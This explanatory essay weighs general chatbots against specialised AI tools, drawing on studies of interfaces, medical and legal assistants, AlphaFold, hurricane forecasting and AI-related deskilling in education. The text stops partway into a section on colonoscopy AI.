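Much professional work takes hours or days, and the business professor Ethan Mollick argued in March 2026 that chatbots are a bad way to do it. His newsletter post, *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, cites a study of finance professionals as evidence that "the chatbot format is actively working against them".

*Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 professionals who had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with the help of GPT-4o. The researchers distinguished intrinsic load, the difficulty of the task itself, from extraneous load, the extra mental effort that badly organised information causes. They divided the valuation into 101 subtasks and estimated load from the chat transcripts, largely by how well the replies kept to the subtasks the user had raised, rather than by asking participants how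 taxed they felt. Finance experts then graded each part of the finished reports.

A rise of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a drop in quality of almost half a point on a scale from 0 to 5, about three times the drop for intrinsic load. Of the habits the researchers measured, switching to subtasks that the user had not asked about was most closely linked to poor work. Replies averaged 404 words, and prompts averaged 34. Less experienced professionals suffered most from disorderly conversations but also gained most from each bit of AI-written material they used.

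These results support Mollick's complaint about walls of text better than his conclusion about chat. Everybody used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether a different interface would have helped. The study was also observational, so a user's existing confusion about part of the valuation might have led to both a messy conversation and poor work. The model wasn't the only source of disorder either. A disorderly prompt predicted fairly well that the same user's next prompt would be disorderly too, whereas the model's reply in between predicted almost nothing. Lepine and colleagues suggest an assistant that detects when a conversation is sprawling and restores some structure, and such an assistant could still be a chatbot.

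### NotebookLM and Claude Design

Google's NotebookLM, renamed Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026, combines conversation with purpose-built controls. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) describes it as the same standalone product with closer links to Google's other services and a secure cloud computer. Its most important control is the list of sources. The user can see which documents are in the collection and check a statement by following its citation. In an ordinary chat, someone who wants an answer based on four particular reports has to say so and trust the model to comply.

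Since an upgrade in June 2026, NotebookLM users no longer have to start with their own documents, because the notebook can build a library of sources from a question (Sood, 2026, *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade*). They still control which sources it includes and cites, but those who accept a ready-made library have to go through the list to know what an answer is based on. The notebook can now also run code and produce spreadsheets and presentations, which makes it less specialised.

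On 17 April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Design, a workspace for slides, prototypes and other visual documents (Glennon, *Claude Just Got a Visual Side*). The user describes what they want, and Claude makes a first version. Anthropic says the user can then continue the conversation, comment on one element, edit the text directly, or adjust spacing, colour and layout with knobs and sliders, some of which Claude makes for the purpose. Several participants in the DimSteer study asked for a similar mix of typing and sliders.

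Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues present Claude Design as an alternative to the chatbot, but it is also part of a chatbot, Claude. Anthropic made it available on all Claude plans, including the free one, in October, according to the company's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026). Anthropic's website lists it among Claude's general capabilities rather than under "Specialized", where Claude Security and Claude Science appear. In November, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) introduced spreadsheets and whiteboards in the same assistant.

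### Where conversation works better

The sliders in these experiments all adjusted writing that the user had already decided on. Someone who knows only that a landlord's letter worries them has nothing to adjust yet, and talking is a sensible way to find out what the problem is. Even Wattenberger called natural language "great at rough direction".

Designers can't foresee every request. Five of the 16 participants in the DimSteer study created their own slider because the existing ones lacked something they wanted. Eight of the 12 people in Zhang and colleagues' study often preferred plain typing for simple, well-defined tasks, where controls weren't always worth the effort. When DirectGPT's users had to change a whole text, for instance by putting a story into the future tense, all of them just typed the request.

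Graphical controls also exclude some people. Dragging a slider with a mouse takes a steady hand and usually sight, and highlighted changes don't help someone who can't see them. With a chatbot, a person can instead dictate a request and listen to the reply. But having to find the right words is also a barrier. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants, who was not a native English speaker, said they might not know what result they wanted, and three others made similar comments. They found it easier to start from suggestions on the screen.

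### When the assistant builds the tool

A generative interface is one that a model builds as needed for a particular task. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with Claude 3.7. Given a request such as "I want to understand quantum physics principles", the model first lists the requirements. It then plans the screens, how the user moves between them, and how each component responds to clicks and other actions. Next, it writes the code for an interactive web page. It also writes a scoring rubric for the request, scores several candidate pages out of 100, and revises the best one until a page reaches 90 or five rounds have passed.

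The researchers had 428 people judge pairs of results, with three judges for each pair. On 100 test requests, the judges preferred the generated page to Claude 3.7's chat reply 84% of the time and the chat reply 12% of the time. Against GPT-4o's chat replies, the figures were 69% and 30%. The researchers then had 76 people each supply five requests of the kind they usually make and compare the results themselves. The generated page had a smaller lead in this test, preferred 50.8% of the time against 41.1% for the chat reply.

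The smaller lead is probably the better guide to everyday use. Claude had written the 100 test requests, which were deliberately balanced between interactive tasks and ordinary questions. The researchers had also removed the interactive extras that Claude 3.7 added to 26% of its chat replies, so the generated pages were compared with a plainer chat than the real product. Preferences also varied by subject. Judges chose the generated page in 94% of comparisons on data analysis, but in only half of those on advanced AI, where a written explanation often worked just as well.

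All these figures measure preference, and the researchers did not test whether anyone learned more physics or made a better decision. The generated pages had their largest lead on looks, 89% to 3% against Claude 3.7's chat. They also won 86.5% of the comparisons in which judges commented on credibility, although many judges thought both answers reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished, tool-like page may make people too confident in content that could be wrong, a concern critics also raise about chatbots' fluent prose. They also warn that generated interfaces may create barriers for people who use assistive technology.

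Their system could take several minutes to refine a page. Commercial assistants now build simpler interactive elements during a conversation. Claude has made adjustable charts since about March 2026, and ChatGPT's Intelligent UI followed in October. Mollick expects this to spread, with AI producing the right interface when it is needed, so companies won't have to design one for every kind of work.

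An assistant that builds a deposit calculator on request could be easier for the tenant to use than a separate legal tool. The tenant would not need to know that such tools exist, and if the form had no field for a burst pipe, they could ask the assistant to add one. Generative interfaces would remove much of the case for many separate tools if ease of use were the only reason to want them.

However, users can ask for a missing option only once they notice its absence, and automatically chosen options can omit a lot. In an earlier test of DimSteer's method, eight people listed the style changes they would want for 20 prompts. The top two sliders matched about 44% of those requests on average. The method looks for variation among the model's own drafts, so it can't discover a style that never appears in them.

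The vendor of a commercial assistant influences which controls appear, through training and the system prompt, and may have reasons to leave some out. Naveed and Fain made a model more willing to disagree by adding a paragraph of instructions, and people were less satisfied with it. A vendor could easily offer that setting as a slider, but an assistant that builds its own controls might produce sliders for tone, length and reading level but never one for disagreement.

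## Are specialised tools better at their jobs?

Sliders and source lists make a tool easier to steer, but people who choose a specialised tool usually expect better results too. Whether they get them depends on how the tool works. A medical or legal assistant typically uses a language model much like the one behind ChatGPT, so its maker has to add something the general assistant lacks. AlphaFold and the new weather models do jobs for which few people would use a chatbot. Of the assistants, the medical ones have had the most thorough testing, and in June 2026 two teams of researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

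### Two medical studies with opposite results

The product was OpenEvidence, the chatbot for doctors. Tools of this kind search guidelines and journal articles for passages that bear on a question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. American clinicians can use OpenEvidence free because it carries advertising, and the company is worth $12 billion, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

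The less favourable study came from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. An early version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only two public tests. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench contains conversations about health, along with physician-written criteria for scoring the replies. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026. This version compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a rival tool from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. The systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, and 100 that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work. The general models did better on all three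 sets.

The 100 real queries are the most informative part because physicians judged the answers. The details are in the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies. Twelve physicians scored answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians scored each answer. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, against 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. Google's AI Overviews, the free summaries above search results, averaged 3.27. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

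OpenEvidence got its lowest mark, 2.84, for clarity, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication more than knowledge. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or made things up.

Later the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the reverse. The study recruited 149 physicians in 36 states to judge answers, in their own specialties, to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For each comparison, a physician saw two unlabelled answers side by side and said which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Across 1,156 comparisons, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five measures. In the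 main analysis, in which physicians saw the answers without citations, it led by 24.7 points on accuracy and 38.8 on source quality.

These points are "win differences":

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

Suppose physicians compare a tool's answers with its rivals' answers ten times. They prefer the tool's answer four times, prefer the rival's twice, and call the other four a tie. The win difference is (4 − 2) ÷ 10, or +20 points, although the tool won fewer than half of its comparisons. The figure also doesn't show how many answers were right. All 20 answers could have been medically sound, and the tool's answers could have been only slightly more precise.

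In the real data, physicians preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a difference of 30.3 points. They called about 40% a tie. Many of the preferences were mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts of "much better", OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
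| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, 100 from users of NYU Langone's GPT | 620 from users of OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench as a check |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, through its website | By software, through a direct connection (an API) |
| Judges | Answer key for MedQA, three AI models for HealthBench, 12 physicians for the real queries | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
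| Form of judgment on the real queries | A mark for each answer | A choice between two answers |
| Ahead | The general models | OpenEvidence |

### Why the results conflict

Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. The NYU queries came from clinicians who had opened a GPT chat, and Feng and colleagues' came from clinicians who had opened OpenEvidence. Doctors may well divide their questions between the two. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who took no part in the NYU study, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

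The NYU study's senior author, Eric Oermann, suggested to Palmer that length was part of the difference, because his colleagues asked short questions and OpenEvidence's users asked far longer ones. This is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues printed. None is longer than a sentence, and one reads "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". The full set of NYU queries is private, so outsiders can't compare the two sets.

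The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench. General models led on the NYU team's 500 HealthBench items, whereas OpenEvidence led on Feng and colleagues' 187, by 14.1 points for accuracy. But the teams used different judges. Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between answers, while the NYU team had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade them against HealthBench's criteria. Those three were also the general models being tested.

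Feng and colleagues tested how far such AI judges can be trusted by giving the three general models in their study the same pairs of answers the physicians saw. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the three models' combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.067 on a scale from −1 to 1). Yet the AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Favouritism among AI judges is therefore a problem, but it doesn't clearly account for OpenEvidence's loss in the NYU study.

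The general models may also have seen the test questions and answers in training, since MedQA and HealthBench are public, and this could have distorted the results. The *Peer Review File* shows that the reviewers pressed this point hard. One also objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench and that, in the original version of the paper, one OpenAI model had graded the replies and another had come top. The journal's editor asked for a remedy and for ratings by clinicians who did not know which system they were marking. In response, the NYU team added the 100 private queries and replaced the single AI grader with three. The same reviewer was still uneasy ("We are being played by the tech companies") and wanted the physicians' ratings to count as the main evidence, and the team agreed.

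Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, nevertheless made training on test items his main criticism. He told Palmer that the study compared a model that had the answers in its training data with one "that has made the active choice not to". His objection is reasonable for the two public tests, but it doesn't apply to the private queries, on which OpenEvidence also lost. The company had other criticisms of those queries, including that the team had not explained how it selected them. Nadler also said that he would not give researchers access for multiple-choice tests. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 the company's new Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA.

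The timing of the tests also put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage on MedQA and HealthBench. The NYU team collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 but queried the general models in February 2026. For the private queries, it collected all the answers in February. OpenEvidence won in June even though newer general models should have made its task harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies and had the highest average on the NYU queries, yet physicians in the later study preferred OpenEvidence to it. OpenEvidence may have improved in the four months between, but outsiders can't check because the company doesn't publish version numbers.

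The NYU team's results may also depend on how they reached OpenEvidence. They had to type every question into the website because the company offered no API. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025; updated July 2026), a study by researchers from Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, later tested several clinical products both by hand and through an API. The updated version reports that answers collected by hand scored lower in every case where the two could be compared, although the two kinds of test took place some weeks apart. The NYU method may therefore have understated what OpenEvidence's system can do. But doctors use the website, so the method may also have been closer to what they see.

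Both groups of physicians have weaknesses. The 12 in the NYU study came from one institution, according to Feng and colleagues, and marked answers without regard to specialty. They often differed by a point on the same answer. Feng and colleagues' group was much larger but self-selected. They sent a mass email to 12,000 doctors, of whom 214 responded and 149 finished. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have widened the lead but does not fully explain it.

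Both sides also had interests in the outcome. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached Feng's team three days after the NYU paper came out. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings for anyone to re-analyse.

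OpenEvidence in turn accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for an API to power their own competing medical AI, and that after the company refused, "this paper coincidentally appeared". It asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital's and the journal's policies required, but declined to comment further. The team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but without a date for the alleged request, the submission date neither supports nor refutes the accusation.

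The choice of questions and the form of judgment seem to be the strongest of these explanations, because in each study they plausibly favoured the side that won. Missing test answers and old versions can explain the results on the public tests but not on the private queries.

Both studies also evaluated finished answers as text. Feng and colleagues displayed every answer in the same layout, which removed any features of OpenEvidence's own page that help doctors check sources. Neither study used the answers to treat patients, or measured whether doctors caught errors or kept control of the decision. The verifiability scores record only raters' impressions, usually formed in about two minutes, of how easy an answer would be to check. The studies therefore can't show that either kind of product gives doctors more agency or patients better health.

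### Other tests of medical AI

Wu and colleagues asked how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made 1,000 variants by changing details. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. An answer could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one.

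Four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the clinical tools did better largely because they left out less. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, but the clinical tools still did better.

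This test is stronger evidence for specialised products than Feng and colleagues' study, because its cases came from neither side's users and the companies did not run it. But it covers only companies that agreed to take part, and it does not include UpToDate's tool.

In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write treatment plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below many AI systems working alone, often because they left out good suggestions. A specialised tool with better answers could lose much of its advantage in the same way.

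Rankings can also change with the form of the question. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems in Chinese. The two built for medicine, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, ranked first and second overall, though OpenEvidence barely beat the general model Kimi-K3 (0.449 to 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1). OpenEvidence ranked seventh on 852 short scenarios that stated the clinical question, but first on 365 laboratory reports from which the systems had to work out the problem themselves. Every system answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guidelines correctly, so a test of medical knowledge alone would hardly have separated them.

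Medical products can add sources, medical training or both, and the evidence for training is mixed. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medically trained models did no better than several general ones. The exception was a version of MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models. It often came second. The models also differed in age and size, so the result does not show that medical training is useless. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. MedGemma's smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A hospital with thousands of scans to process might choose it for the lower cost even if it were only equally accurate.

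### Legal research

Lawyers have similar products, and a false answer is often easier to prove in law than in medicine because readers can check whether a cited case exists and supports the claim. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put just over 200 questions to GPT-4 and to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it.

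Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, against 43% for GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was also accurate most often, at 65%. Westlaw's tool was accurate in 42% of cases, below GPT-4's 49%, because it also gave many incomplete answers. The specialised tools made fewer false statements but did not reliably give more good answers, and both still hallucinated despite vendors' claims about eliminating hallucinations.

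Retrieval can fail even when it finds a real case, because the law may have changed since. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

GPT-4 had no access to a legal database or the web in that study, so the comparison partly measured the value of looking things up. ChatGPT could search the web by October 2025, when the testing company Vals AI published a report comparing it with three specialised legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Vals AI tested them on about 200 questions, which lawyers also answered. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the legal tools on accuracy, at about 80%, but they scored higher on the quality of the sources they cited, with 76% to ChatGPT's 70%.

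The two legal studies used different questions and products, so they don't measure a trend exactly. The Vals AI comparison also did not include Westlaw and Lexis, the best-known research services. Still, giving the general assistant a search tool seems to have removed much of the specialised products' advantage on accuracy, while a collection of good legal sources remained useful. In the main analysis by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence's largest lead in physicians' ratings was also for source quality. A lawyer who has to cite authority in court may reasonably pay for better sources, even if ChatGPT reaches the right conclusion just as often.

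### AlphaFold and hurricane forecasts

Task-specific models have a much clearer record. AlphaFold's developers could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that by 2020 held about 170,000 protein structures from decades of laboratory work.

AlphaFold also compares the sequence with those of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so these paired changes give clues about which parts of the protein lie close together. AlphaFold outputs a set of coordinates with a confidence estimate for each part, so a biologist can see which regions to distrust.

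Predicted protein structures can be checked just as precisely. Once a laboratory has determined a structure, researchers can measure how far each predicted atom is from its real position. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone in the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The contest avoids both problems in the medical studies, because entrants cannot have trained on the answers and the scores do not depend on a panel's preferences.

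Google DeepMind's hurricane model has similar advantages. According to *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), the company trained it on reconstructions of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 storms from the previous 45 years. The model produces 50 possible scenarios for a storm, up to 15 days ahead. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storm's actual location than those of the leading European physics-based system.

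DeepMind's model then forecast storms that formed after it was built. For the 2025 Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, calculated that its five-day forecasts were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the American government's main global model. Researchers could check each forecast within days by measuring its distance from the storm's actual position, in units that everyone accepts.

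These successes show what a narrow model can do when data are plentiful, the output has a fixed form and predictions can be checked against real outcomes. A tenant's dispute over a deposit meets none of these conditions, and neither does much of medicine, where specialists may disagree about the best next step. The models are also limited to the predictions they were built to make. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town needs more than an accurate storm track, and a protein's shape alone does not show that a drug will work.

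### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against specialisation in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into AI systems, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes those systems. His examples include chess, where programs built on massive search beat those that tried to capture how masters think, and speech recognition, where statistical methods and later deep learning displaced hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

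Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model trained specially for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then got 90.2% from GPT-4 with no additional medical training. They gave the model similar worked examples, asked it to reason step by step, and combined several attempts at each question. The NYU team explained its own results similarly in the *Peer Review File*, suggesting that scale and general reasoning may matter more than medical tuning for some tasks. It also accepted a reviewer's point that specialised tuning could become more valuable again if the gains from scale slow down.

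AlphaFold and the hurricane model are consistent with Sutton's argument, which is about how developers build systems and doesn't require one product to do every job. Both are neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and both beat methods that relied more on hand-built scientific rules. AlphaFold's development also partly fits his argument. The 2021 version contained many components designed around the geometry of proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced some of them with a more general technique also used in image generators, and could handle DNA and drug-like molecules as well as proteins.

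The hurricane model still depended on physics, however, because it trained on reconstructions of past weather made by combining observations with physics-based models. Without decades of specialised work by meteorologists, the general method would have had much less to learn from. AlphaFold relied in the same way on the laboratories that filled the Protein Data Bank.

The lesson threatens some advantages of products built on general models more than others. A company that spends heavily on training a model in medicine may find that the next general model has as much medical knowledge. A company that mainly supplies sources and a good way to search them can switch to the better model and keep its sources and search system. But makers of general assistants can add sources too, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenEvidence's lead over newer general models in June 2026 shows that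 more powerful models had not yet made its additions worthless, at least for the questions its own users ask.

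## Whether narrower tools protect skill and judgment

A specialised tool might be better for its user than a chatbot even if its answers are no better. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue, using spreadsheets as an example, that people who still frame the problem and judge the result keep practising both skills. They argue that chatbot users lose these skills too gradually to notice.

### Less effort and less skill

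Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability. A tool can save effort without causing this loss, since someone who adds up a bill on a calculator may still be able to do it on paper. To detect deskilling, researchers have to take the tool away and compare the person's performance with their own earlier performance or with that of people who never had the tool. A learner who uses a tool can also fail to acquire the skill. Most of the experiments concern learners, whose progress over an afternoon is much easier to measure than a professional's decline over years.

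*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a well-known study by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, used electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the unaided group. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues cite the study as evidence that chatbots may impede deeper thinking. But it mainly measured effort, and people naturally work less hard while software does much of their writing.

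A fourth session came closer to testing for deskilling, because people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain activity still showed weaker connections than that of people who had written unaided from the start. But only 18 people took part in this session, and no group wrote unaided all four times, so there was no matching group to compare them with. Brain connectivity also does not measure how well someone can write.

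### Three ways to practise mathematics

A much larger experiment tested how students performed once they no longer had the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered. The students then practised on a set of problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

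During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others also had GPT Base, and a third group had GPT Tutor. Both tools used GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT's, and they differed only in their hidden instructions, which the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reproduces. The instructions for GPT Base told the model to tutor the student, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. Those for GPT Tutor included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. They told the model to ask what the student had tried, to start with as little help as possible, and never to give the full solution.

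One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would typically get an equation. GPT Tutor was instructed to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, it was to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. The student still had to find the correct slope, 2/3, and use it to reach 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

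| Group | Practice score | Compared with no AI | Exam score, without AI | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | | 32% | |
| GPT Base | 42% | 48% higher | 27% | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 127% higher | 32% | No significant difference |

The scores are shares of the available marks. Each AI group's score is the no-AI average plus the researchers' estimate of that tool's effect.

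GPT Base raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam results. GPT Tutor raised practice scores far more, but its students' exam results were not measurably different from those of students who had used a textbook. A school that looked only at practice scores would have badly overestimated both tools.

The chat format can't explain the difference, because both tools were chatbots. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with their tool than students using GPT Base. The range of topics each tool allowed probably doesn't explain it either. GPT Tutor's instructions ruled out other topics, but students using GPT Base mostly asked it for the answers to the same mathematics problems.

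However, GPT Tutor had two advantages over GPT Base, because it had the correct solution and withheld it from students. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have misled students. To check, the researchers compared problems where it made many errors with those where it made few. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Simple arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did. The researchers concluded that students were mostly copying, and that they did worse in the exam because they had used the tool as a "crutch".

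The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. This supports the claim that people may not notice their own loss of skill, and it means that a user's impression is a poor guide to which tool teaches well. The exam came right after practice, so it didn't measure what the students remembered months later.

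### Newer models and longer periods

The problem seems to persist with current assistants, which are newer than GPT-4 and rarely get school algebra wrong. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on fractions, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used it did worse than the others and were less persistent. The model's mistakes can't easily explain this, because it had the right answers.

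AI help doesn't always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. One group could only browse the web, another had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. The groups did not differ significantly in an unaided exam, although students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. The advice produced no benefit. Unlike GPT Tutor's instructions, which constrained the tool, it relied on students to restrain themselves. But unrestricted ChatGPT did no harm in this trial, so the advice had little to prevent.

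In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI users held an average of 27 of the 64 discs in a board game, against 22 for people playing without help, but had no reliable advantage when they later played alone. The players who did best with AI also tended to do worse without it, perhaps because they had let it choose more of their moves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. The study relied on differences in how easily students could hand a problem to AI and whether anyone was supervising them, rather than on experimental groups.

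### Tutors that ask questions

A Socratic assistant responds mainly with questions about the user's reasoning. Xi, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested one with 94 university students. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues report that its users got higher marks for their research projects and scored significantly higher on reflective thinking. In interviews, the users said they felt it reduced the dependence they associated with chatbots. But project marks and reflection scores don't measure what the students could do without the assistant.

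Namaziandost and Teng (2026), in *AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots*, assigned 90 male learners of English in Iran to a Socratic assistant, a generic chatbot or no AI. The Socratic group gained most in critical thinking and argumentation. But a generic chatbot usually supplies answers and also asks fewer questions than a Socratic assistant, so this kind of comparison can't easily show which difference matters.

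*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two. In the study, 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland wrote an essay on whether AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots used the same small open-weight model and the same interface, and were instructed not to provide answers or essay text. The control chatbot used a single tutoring prompt. The other, MAIKE, first looked for weak points in the essay, then chose a critical question about one of them and kept a running summary of the student's reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a student writes that getting the right answer means having learned, and MAIKE asks how a right answer shows that.

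MAIKE's users devoted more of their messages to ideas (56%, against 44% in the control group), but their essays did not improve more often. Teachers gave a higher overall score to the final draft of 12 of the 30 MAIKE students and 13 of the 32 control students whose work the researchers analysed. Three control students' essays got worse and none of the MAIKE students' did, but these numbers are too small to show much. An earlier Socratic chatbot from the same team clearly outperformed a typical one, but that test used simulated students.

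The sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for MAIKE. The study also did not measure unaided skill, because students could use their chatbot throughout the revision. Still, the results suggest that elaborate questioning adds little to the finished essay when the simpler chatbot also refuses to write it.

A tutor can also help by choosing what a student should practise. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which did not give answers directly. For one group, an algorithm used the students' code and chats to decide when they were ready for harder problems, while the others followed a fixed sequence. The group with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, one of the researchers, pointed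 out that students often don't know what to ask. A specialised tool can set the next exercise for them, whereas a chatbot that waits for questions leaves that choice to the student.

### A narrow tool that may have weakened its users

The strongest counterexample to the claim that narrow tools protect skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the live picture. Such a system performs one task without any conversation, and the doctor still steers the camera and judges each marked spot. If narrow scope were enough to protect skill, doctors using these systems should have kept theirs.

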